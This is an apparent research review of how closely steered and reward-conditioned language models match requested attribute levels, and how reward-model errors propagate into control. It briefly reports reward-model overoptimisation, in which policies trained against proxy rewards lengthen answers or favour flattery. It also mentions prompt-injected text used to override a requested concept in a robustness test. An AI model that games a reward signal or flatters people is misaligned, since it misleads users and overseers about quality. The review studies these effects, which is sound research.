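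Zhang and colleagues tested two small language models on ordinary prompts from HelpSteer2 and programming prompts from Code-UltraFeedback. Each request specified scores from 0 to 4 for five attributes. For HelpSteer2, these were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives the distance from the target, which is the sum of the absolute gaps for all five attributes.

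| Prompts and target | Model | No target | Target in the prompt | Adjusted hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4-4-4-2-2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.16 |
| Ordinary, 4-4-4-2-2 | Phi-4-mini | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| Ordinary, 3-3-3-2-2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Ordinary, 3-3-3-2-2 | Phi-4-mini | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| Programming, 3-3-3-3-3 | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
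| Programming, 3-3-3-3-3 | Phi-4-mini | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Programming, 2-2-2-2-2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.95 | 2.85 | 1.95 |
| Programming, 2-2-2-2-2 | Phi-4-mini | 3.65 | 3.64 | 2.80 |

Writing the target into the prompt and adjusting the hidden state both left most of the gap between requested and achieved scores. Writing the target into the prompt reduced the gap only slightly, by at most 0.10 points across five attributes. Adjusting the hidden state reduced it by 1% to 11% on ordinary prompts and by 9% to 34% on programming prompts.

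Zhang and colleagues also counted exact matches on all five attributes, leaving out prompts where the unmodified model had already hit the target. Requests in the prompt succeeded in 2% to 9% of the remaining cases, and adjustment succeeded in 7% to 31%. A method can produce exact matches even when it increases the average distance to the target. MAT-Steer, another steering method, increased Phi-4-mini's average distance to the 3-3-3-2-2 target from 2.76 to 2.86 but matched it exactly in 8.7% of cases.

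The comparison doesn't include RiC or any other model trained on reward labels, so its finding that a number in the prompt has little effect may not apply to them. RiC's training is meant to teach the model what the numbers mean.

In the same paper, trade-off quality improved much more than tracking. Zhang and colleagues measured the area covered by the best combinations of coherence and complexity found on HelpSteer2, and their method increased it by 80%, from 7.03 to 12.66. On the same dataset, the method reduced the distance from the targets by no more than 11%. The two tests involve different attributes and requests, which may explain part of the difference. The area also depends on the best individual responses, so a wide scatter can increase it, while the distance counts every response.

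A steeper response curve does not by itself show better tracking either. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares requesting a level from 1 to 7 in the prompt with using a control that strengthens or suppresses an attribute during generation. A language model judged the results on the same scale, and the control gave a steeper slope on 30 of 35 dimensions. A steeper slope helps if the prompt has too little effect, but a slope of 1.5 would also count as steeper than a slope of 1, at which the output changes by as much as the request. The control's middle setting, 4, leaves the model unchanged, so it matches the request only if the model's usual text rates a 4.

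## How closely recent language models match a requested attribute level

The SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context papers train models on scored text but rarely check how closely the output matches a requested score. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure this match carefully, but mostly in models that were not trained on scores and receive the request only in an ordinary prompt.

### Missed levels and unrequested changes

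Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite texts and measured how far the results were from the requested levels of four attributes. They chose attributes that a formula can score, so that scoring errors wouldn't be mistaken for the models' errors. The scale for each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of scores from 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps.

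| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, from sentence length and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Balance of nouns and adjectives against pronouns, verbs and adverbs | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average length of a stretch before its words become repetitive | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

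The source text, the target and the result are each a point in this four-dimensional space. The steering error is the distance from the target to the result. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the line from source to target, divided by the size of the requested change.
- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that line, divided by the size of the actual change.

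Suppose a user asks a model to lower a 650-word text from reading grade 10.9 to 6.8 without changing anything else. The model returns 364 words at grade 7.9.

| Attribute | Source | Target | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Length | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the other two attributes stay the same, the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. The error in reading difficulty accounts for 20% of the squared error. The unrequested shortening accounts for the other 80%, which would be missed if only reading difficulty were scored. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The actual change is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.36 = 0.55.

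In pilot runs for *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) found that current language models wrote passages that were too short, and that the shortfall grew as the requested difficulty fell. To correct for this, the researchers asked for 1.4 times the desired number of words at the easiest of five levels and made no correction at the two hardest.

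### How far prompted models miss

The main test by Chang and colleagues has 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. The standard prompt describes the size of each change in words instead of numbers, such as "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5. The researchers grouped targets and results into the same coarse steps before scoring, so a model didn't have to guess an exact number.

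The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for levels picked at random. Returning every text unchanged is a more informative baseline and would give an error of about 0.67, based on a rough calculation from the sampling rule that ignores the grouping into steps. The two models' outputs were therefore only about a third closer to the target than the original texts were.

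Larger models came closer to the requested level. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. Orthogonality stayed high, with a median of at least 0.718 for every model. Chang and colleagues conclude that side effects (unintended changes) are the main obstacle.

That figure separates the two kinds of error less cleanly than in the worked example, because each request in the main test involves three attributes. Suppose a user wants equal changes in all three, and the model makes only one of them, in full. Its orthogonality is 0.82, although it made no unrequested changes. If it makes two of the three changes, its orthogonality is still 0.58. High orthogonality can therefore come from uneven responses to the requested attributes as well as from changes in the fourth attribute.

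When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and didn't mention formality, the text also tended to become more formal. The model's median error was larger for requests that moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535) than for requests that moved them in the same direction (0.404). Correlations in the source texts don't fully explain such links between attributes. In rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B, many of the correlations changed sign once Chang and colleagues accounted for the source text and the request.

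Unrequested changes can also go beyond style. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* that steering a model towards joy could make it less careful about privacy.

More elaborate prompts brought responses slightly closer to the requested level but didn't eliminate unrequested changes. These prompts included a scale from 1 to 10, a request to plan the edits first and an instruction not to change anything else. Generating several responses and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

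### Training on the distance to the target

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more for smaller steering errors. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table gives mean results for 1,024 requests on texts the model hadn't seen in training.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
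|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A model that returned every text unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1, and the untrained model's 0.986 is barely better. It copied the source word for word in 13.2% of cases, and most of its other rewrites stayed close to the original. Its low orthogonality is therefore partly due to how little it changed the texts.

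Training on the full error reduced the distance to the target by 60%, well below the distance for the best of 128 attempts. Almost all of the improvement was in reaching the requested level. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its results table gives that figure for the best of 128 attempts.) Because orthogonality is the unrequested share of the actual change, and the trained model changes texts much more, the unrequested changes probably grew in absolute terms.

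In one of the paper's examples, the trained model was asked to make a news text less formal and also made it harder to read. The model added adverbs and interjections, and the formality score fell by 17.3 points. These additions lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words. The reading-grade formula adds 0.39 grades for each extra word per sentence, so the longer sentences raised the reading grade by 3.9. Shorter words lowered it by 1.2, for a net increase of 2.7 grades.

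Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes easier to control separately, because orthogonality no longer depended on whether a request moved them in the same or opposite directions. But the difference shrank mainly because mean orthogonality worsened for same-direction requests, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposite-direction requests, it improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

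### Response curves that are too steep or too flat

Zhou and colleagues asked three commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, for passages at five levels of difficulty. They scored each passage by averaging four reading-grade formulas. Only 21% to 32% of passages fell within the requested band. Adding the errors they report to the centre of each band gives an approximate response curve.

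| Level | Requested grades | Centre | Achieved grade, range across the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–8 | 7 | 4–5 |
| 2 | 8–10 | 9 | 6–7 |
| 3 | 10–12 | 11 | 17–18 |
| 4 | 12–14 | 13 | 22–25 |
| 5 | 14–20 | 17 | 26–29 |

The requests span 10 grades and the results span more than 20, so the achieved grade rises on average by more than two for each grade requested. About half of the rise comes between levels 2 and 3, as if the models had one style for easy text and another for academic text. The prompt may also have left the levels undefined, since the paper defines the bands for the scoring code but doesn't quote the prompt.

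*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* reports the opposite error. When the smaller model Qwen3-8B received levels from 1 to 7 in its prompt, the average slope was 0.32, so raising the request from lowest to highest changed the AI judge's rating by only about 1.9 points. A control that acts during generation raised the average slope to 0.61. The slopes' average distance from 1 was 0.69 with prompts and 0.40 with this control. Both distances are almost exactly 1 minus the average slope, as expected if nearly every slope was below 1, so the steeper slopes were a real improvement in tracking. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, which could have flattened the measured slopes.

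The two studies use different models, attributes and scoring, so comparing them can't explain why one curve is too steep and the other too flat. Both show that a number or level in a prompt has no reliable meaning until someone measures how the model responds to it.

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to change a language model's hidden states while it writes, with an adjustable strength. The network learns to express traits such as humour or sycophancy from examples, without any target scores. They then measured the average trait score on a scale from 0 to 100 at several strengths, and used the resulting curve to find the strength for a requested score. On new questions, requests for sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

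Across seven traits, the mean error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the language model. Always producing a score of 50 would give a mean error of 20 points over the four targets for each trait. But the reported errors cover only targets within the range measured beforehand, which included 14 to 22 of each model's 28 targets. They also compare each target with the average of 100 responses, so single responses could be much further off.

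The same correction could work for a conditioned policy whose achieved values rise steadily with the requested values but don't match them. If a request for 8 produces a 6, a user who wants a 6 can request 8. But the correction can't extend the range of values the policy can achieve. With a slope of 0.32 on a seven-point scale, most levels are out of reach whatever the user requests. The curve also has to be measured again whenever the model changes. After Jin and colleagues trained one of their controllers further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

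### Conditioning from the start of pretraining

All these methods add control to a finished language model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo and colleagues instead built control into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Their main model, MANCELLE-3B, has about 3 billion parameters.

Its labels mark which features are present in a stretch of text. To produce them, the researchers ran each stretch of roughly 256 tokens through another language model and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They grouped the useful features into 844 units. Each label lists some units as present and some as absent, and omits the rest. A separate part of the network processes the label, and the text can't change the result.

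They also had to make the model depend on the label. If C is the preceding text, F the label and Y the next stretch, the most that the label can reduce the prediction loss is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

where H is the remaining uncertainty and I is the information that the label adds to the preceding text. If the preceding text already reveals the features, I is zero and the model has no reason to use the label. A Decision Transformer faces the same problem when recent actions reveal the player's skill. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between stretches and shuffled the continuations, so that the label often described a change the preceding text couldn't predict.

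In a test of 100 concepts, such as loans and mortgages, MANCELLE-3B had to answer ordinary questions while expressing a given concept. An AI judge scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2. MANCELLE-3B reached 1.31 at the highest strength tested. Two ordinary models of similar size, prompted to express the concepts, scored 1.19 and 1.21, and the differences are within the noise. Both wrote more fluently than MANCELLE-3B, but they had also trained on far more text.

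The cleaner comparison is between two smaller models trained on the same data: a conditioned model with 412 million parameters and a label channel, and a control with 399 million parameters and no label channel. When the researchers added text to the prompts to suppress the requested concept, the conditioned model still scored 1.25 to 1.50, depending on the attack, while the control scored at most 0.83 with its best steering method. A request in a separate channel is evidently harder to override than one that competes with other text in the prompt.

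This is evidence of strong control, but not of accurate levels. The labels record only presence or absence, so training gives the model no examples of a concept at half strength. The strength setting doesn't work as a target either:

| Strength | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The judge's scale is also uneven. Human raters gave average scores of 0.28, 1.33 and 1.62 to responses that the judge had scored 0, 1 and 2, so by their ratings, the judge's step from 1 to 2 is much smaller than its step from 0 to 1.

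### What prompted models can show about trained ones

A prompted model's gap poorly predicts how well the model can do after training. Castillo and colleagues gave the same instructions to one 2.8-billion-parameter model before and after training it on conversations with a requested concept, and its concept score rose from 0.45 to 1.61. Chang and colleagues' trained model improved to a similar degree on a measure of distance.

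When a model is only prompted, part of the gap also comes from misunderstanding the scale. A model trained on scored text has seen examples of text rated 2 and 4 for humour, while a prompted model has to guess what the numbers mean. The steep and flat curves above therefore don't imply that SteerLM or Rewards-in-Context would have the same errors.

Links between attributes are more likely to carry over to models trained on scores, because these models usually start from the same kind of language model and their training data often contain correlated ratings as well. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, training directly penalised the distance to the target. This removed most of the error in level, but unrequested changes remained about the same share of the total change. SteerLM's main training stage only trains the model to predict the words of a labelled response, so it puts even less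 pressure on the model to keep the other attributes fixed, unless the label also specifies them.

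## Whether errors in the reward model become errors in control

Models trained on scored text can learn from incorrect scores, a problem that prompted models don't have. In SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context (RiC), most of these scores come from a reward model, so the policy may match a requested score that doesn't measure what the user thinks it does.

Suppose a user asks for a helpfulness of 4. The reward model gives the response a 4, but a large panel of careful raters would give it an average of 3. The panel's average is the true quality here, since it is what the score is meant to estimate. The score gap, which is the reward model's score minus the target, is 0. The quality gap, which is the true quality minus the target, is −1. RiC's published evaluations can measure only the score gap, because the same reward models labelled the training data and scored the test responses.

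### Asking for 2 and getting 1.33

Take the possible responses to one prompt. Write X for a response's true quality, U for the reward model's error and L = X + U for the label. Assume that X and U are independent and that both have a normal distribution with mean 0. For normal variables, the average quality of the responses with label l is

E[X | L = l] = l × Cov(X, L) / Var(L)

Because U is independent of X, Cov(X, L) is just Var(X), and Var(L) is Var(X) + Var(U). So

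E[X | L = l] = l × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a more general version of this formula to explain why a high reward-model score tends to overstate quality. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, responses with a label of 2 have an average true quality of 2 × 1/1.5 = 1.33 and an average error of 0.67.

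A perfectly trained policy with a target of 2 reproduces the logged responses labelled 2, so the true quality of its responses also averages 1.33. The reward model still scores each response 2, because it makes the same error each time it scores the same text. The score gap is therefore 0, while the quality gap is −0.67. Only about one response in eight has a true quality of 2 or more.

A scorer whose errors are independent of the reward model's would not tend to overrate the same responses. It would give them 1.33 on average, which reveals the quality gap. A scorer that shares some of the reward model's errors reveals less of the gap. For example, if its errors have the same variance as the reward model's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it gives the responses 1.67 on average, which hides half of the gap.

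The shrinkage looks milder when quality and labels are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The slope is then the correlation between them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the error variance divided by the quality variance. In the example it is 0.82, so a request for 2 standard deviations above average yields 1.63.

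### Errors that cancel and errors that shift the curve

A constant error in the reward model is harmless if the labels are normalised. If the model overrates everything by half a point, RiC removes the error by subtracting the average score. On a fixed rating scale like SteerLM's, the error remains, and every output falls half a point short of the requested quality.

Errors that depend only on the prompt can cancel in the average across prompts, but they remain in individual responses. Many reward models learn by predicting which of two responses to the same prompt people preferred. As Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper, this doesn't determine the level of the scores, since adding any number that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. The reward model could score all responses to one prompt 1 point too high and all responses to another 1 point too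 low. A policy with a target of 1 would then produce responses with a true quality of 0 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. The response curve would show no error, but the mean absolute gap would be 1.

*InfAlign* (2024) reports a related problem for a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons. The researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and the relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt. The same target score can therefore be ordinary for one prompt and extreme for another.

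Reward models that learn to predict ratings may avoid the shrinkage altogether. Wang and colleagues train theirs with squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average rating of responses it can't tell apart. When such a model is unsure, its predictions stay near the middle, so it underrates the best responses and overrates the worst. Its errors then have a negative covariance with quality instead of being independent of it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses correlated errors of this kind. If C is the covariance between quality and error, the slope of the quality curve becomes

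(Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(U) + 2C)

For an ideal predictor, C = −Var(U) and the slope is exactly 1. Responses labelled 2 then have an average true quality of 2.

The improvement leaves the policy with fewer examples to learn from at high targets. In the example, an ideal predictor would multiply every label by 2/3, so a response labeled 3 would now be labeled 2, and labels of at least 2 would drop from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 140. The quality of single responses also still varies around the target, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

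### A reward model that prefers long answers

Suppose the reward model's error comes entirely from a preference for length. Let V be a response's length in standard deviations from the average, independent of quality, and let the label be L = X + 0.71V. The error again has a variance of 0.5, so the quality curve is the same as before, but the policy's responses now also change in length.

| Target | Average true quality | Average length, in standard deviations |
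|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.33 | −0.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.94 |

The policy has learned correctly from its labels that high-scoring responses are longer, so it writes longer responses when the user asks for quality. *FAST* (2022) describes the same kind of problem in text generators whose control labels come from a classifier and correlate with unrelated features.

If the policy is also given an accurate label for length, the error shifts the quality curve instead of flattening it. When the user requests average length, V is 0 and a label of 2 means a true quality of 2. When the user requests text one standard deviation longer, length accounts for 0.71 of the label and true quality falls to 1.29. For text one standard deviation shorter, true quality rises to 2.71. SteerLM's verbosity label could have this effect, but nobody has tested it.

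Conditioning limits the damage from reward model errors. A perfectly trained policy with an in-distribution target only reproduces the kinds of responses in its log, so in the example its answers are about one standard deviation longer than average, whereas a policy trained to maximise the reward can keep making its answers longer. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that models trained by reinforcement learning to write long responses scored drastically lower on the reward model that stood in for the true reward.

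### Why the ends of the range are worst

With independent normal errors, the quality gap in the example is −l/3 for a target l. The gap is 0 for an average target, and its size grows in proportion to the target's distance from the average. A below-average target yields higher quality than requested, so a request for −2 delivers −1.33.

Rating scales have the same problem for a simpler reason. On a scale with a maximum of 4, a response labeled 2 may deserve a 1 or a 3, and these errors can cancel out when averaged. But no response can deserve more than a 4, so every error among responses labeled 4 lowers the average rating they deserve.

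Rare but large errors can do more harm. For example, a hypothetical reward model might score 99% of responses exactly and overrate the other 1% by 3 points, with true quality again having a standard deviation of 1.

| Target | Share of matching responses that are overrated | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.87 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.57 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.16 |

Responses with a true quality of 4 are so rare that responses overrated as 4 outnumber them. A request for 4 therefore produces lower true quality than a request for 2, even though the reward model's scores match the request perfectly in both cases. SteerLM and RiC usually request scores at or near the top of the range, where these errors matter most.

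Gao and colleagues saw a similar downturn when they optimised language models against imperfect reward models. True quality, as measured by a larger "gold" reward model, first rose and then fell. They note that independent normal errors can't produce this fall, because the formula above always gives higher quality for a higher score.

### How accurate the labels are

Even human ratings are quite noisy. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between HelpSteer2 annotators with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

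| Attribute | First ratings | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Kappa is roughly the share of the variance in one person's ratings that raters have in common. By the formula above, a policy trained directly on one person's ratings would then have a quality slope of about 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for complexity. Averaging three people's ratings would raise these to 0.92 and 0.69. The true slopes are probably lower, because Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the responses with the largest disagreements. The original HelpSteer dataset had only one rater per response.

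A reward model can average out much of this noise by learning from thousands of ratings, but it adds errors of its own. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. On the RewardBench test in 2024, NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer2 model reached 92.0%. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, but only 79.1% with Open Assistant ratings and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer ratings. The first SteerLM models used ratings from these last two datasets.

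Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, so doubling them all wouldn't change it. But under the assumptions of the first example, accuracy on random pairs of responses determines the slope. If ρ is the correlation between labels and quality, accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π and the slope is ρ². An accuracy of 70% then implies a slope of 0.35, 80% implies 0.65 and 90% implies 0.90. RewardBench's pairs aren't random, so its percentages don't convert directly to slopes.

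A reward model's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a policy that maximises its reward will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped preferences. Each model in turn served as the ground truth, and policies were optimised against the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it was trained by reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed quite differently.

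More recent work shows that many errors are systematic. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. The pairs target known weaknesses, so 39.4% isn't a general error rate.

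The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. A policy trained on such labels would probably produce more of these features at high targets, even though people mildly dislike them. Part of the bias comes from the training data. For example, when only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Training on extra pairs that penalise the exaggerated features reduced the disagreement to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

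*RewardVerse* (2026) compares the score levels of six video reward models with human ratings, which is closer to what a conditioned policy needs. Most of the models gave scores in a narrow band or shifted towards one end of the scale. One scorer's predictions averaged 0.77 points above the human ratings overall and 1.68 points above them for pacing. If the pacing error is the same at every level, a policy trained on those labels would produce pacing that humans rate at about 2.3 when asked for 4.

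Errors can also depend on who wrote the text. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue or undervalue the responses of particular language models relative to human preferences. HelpSteer2 contains responses from people and several generations of models, so a high label could partly reflect the style of a favoured model. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), reward models consistently overestimated the chance that a partly finished solution would turn out correct, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Recalibration removed most of the bias.

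A well-calibrated reward model may still assign the wrong absolute scores. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3%, but that figure covers only the model's confidence about which of two responses is better. It doesn't show whether a response scored 4 deserves a 4.

### What experiments with wrong labels have found

Image generators provide the closest measured parallel. A conditional generator learns from images with class labels, such as "cat" or "dog", and produces an image of the requested class. According to *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018), a standard generator trained on randomly corrupted labels produces images from classes other than the requested one. By Bayes' rule, if half of the training images labelled "cat" show something else, a perfectly trained generator asked for a cat produces something else half the time.

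*Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that performance fell significantly after the researchers flipped half of the labels at random. Their remedy was to model how often each true class receives each label. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, applied a similar correction to diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, and the images matched the requested class better. Results improved even on standard datasets without added noise, which suggests that those datasets already contain wrong labels.

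Reward maximisation can tolerate many wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning with up to 30% wrong reference answers performed, in most settings, nearly as well as those trained on correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) reports that a model could still learn from the relative order of rewards after the researchers added strong random noise.

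These results don't carry over to conditioned policies. Reward maximisation depends on good responses receiving higher rewards than bad ones on average, but a conditioned policy reproduces the mix of good and bad responses under each label. If 30% of the responses labelled "high" are bad, a perfectly trained policy given the target "high" produces bad responses 30% of the time.

### Second scorers and human judges

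In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to rank three models' responses to 80 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. With SteerLM at its usual high setting, the volunteers preferred it to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons and to a model trained by reinforcement learning in 62.9%. Asking for top scores therefore produces text that people like, but this test, like SteerLM's benchmarks, covers only one setting.

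An AI judge is a cheaper second scorer, but it may share the reward model's errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred the more flattering response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. If the reward model and the judge both reward flattery, comparing their scores won't reveal the quality gap.

*Steerable by Design* used separate scorers to train and evaluate an attacker that suppresses requested concepts. A small judge supplied the training rewards, and a larger model supplied the published scores. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.875 on 800 new responses. But the small judge was trained on about 60,000 of the larger model's ratings, so it probably copied some of the larger model's errors.

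For conditioned language models, the quality gap due to reward-model error has been derived but not measured. A simple test, which Gao and colleagues suggested in a 2022 footnote, would be to condition a policy on each reward-model score and measure the gold score it achieves. They didn't run it, and neither the SteerLM papers nor the RiC paper reports such a measurement. The derivation also assumes perfect training. In practice, a policy may also miss the requested reward-model score, and the two errors can compound. In the first example, if a request for 2 produced responses that the reward model scored at 1.5, their true quality would be about 1.

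### ChipNeMo, where a general model graded expert answers

*ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical case in which the labels may have done harm. The researchers were building an assistant for NVIDIA's chip designers, and experts had written about 1,400 example questions and answers for it. An attribute model trained only on general conversations gave these examples somewhat low scores for quality, helpfulness and correctness, and the researchers used those labels unchanged.

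They trained models with and without the expert examples, using either SteerLM or ordinary fine-tuning, which has no labels. Some models could also retrieve passages from design documents. Human evaluators rated the models' answers to 88 chip-design questions on a 7-point scale.

| Training method | Retrieval | Without expert examples | With expert examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | No | 5.12 | 4.80 | −0.32 |
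| SteerLM | Yes | 5.68 | 5.26 | −0.42 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.68 | 4.89 | +0.21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | 5.06 | 5.06 | 0 |

The same examples made the SteerLM model worse but left the ordinary model unchanged or slightly better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between their data and the labelling system. If the attribute model underrated expert answers, SteerLM learned them as mediocre responses, and asking for the highest quality would steer the model away from them.

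However, the SteerLM models also went through their data twice, while the ordinary models did so only once. Liu and colleagues had found in separate experiments that repeating the expert examples quickly led to overfitting, with the model giving irrelevant answers from the training set. The extra pass could explain some or all of the drop.

The expert examples also helped SteerLM on other tasks. Its success rate on easy scripts for an in-house design tool rose from 19% to 49%, although an ordinary model trained on the same examples reached 61%. Scoring the examples too low evidently didn't stop SteerLM from learning from them. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the requested scores or have experts check the labels, so ChipNeMo is only suggestive evidence that errors in the reward model become errors in control, and it gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

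### Why simulated agents are different

In robot simulations and Atari games, the same program computes the logged rewards and the achieved return. The labels are exact, and the score gap equals the quality gap as long as the reward is what the user cares about.

In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately corrupted states, actions or rewards in 30% of the steps in robot datasets. The Decision Transformer held up better than many methods based on value functions, especially with only a tenth of the data. But the researchers measured its score, not how well it followed a range of targets.

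Independent errors in single rewards should matter little for tracking, because they partly cancel when the rewards are summed into a return. If the rewards in a 1,000-step episode have a standard deviation of 3 points, and 300 of them get a random error between −3 and +3, the errors in the return have a standard deviation of only about 30 points. Returns in halfcheetah-medium-replay span about 5,620 points. But a text response usually gets only one label per attribute, so an error in that label isn't offset by others.

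Even in simulated tasks, learned value functions can introduce errors like those of a reward model. Doctor, for example, may choose the wrong action if its predicted values are too high. But the simulator still computes the exact return, so the mistake appears in the measured gap.
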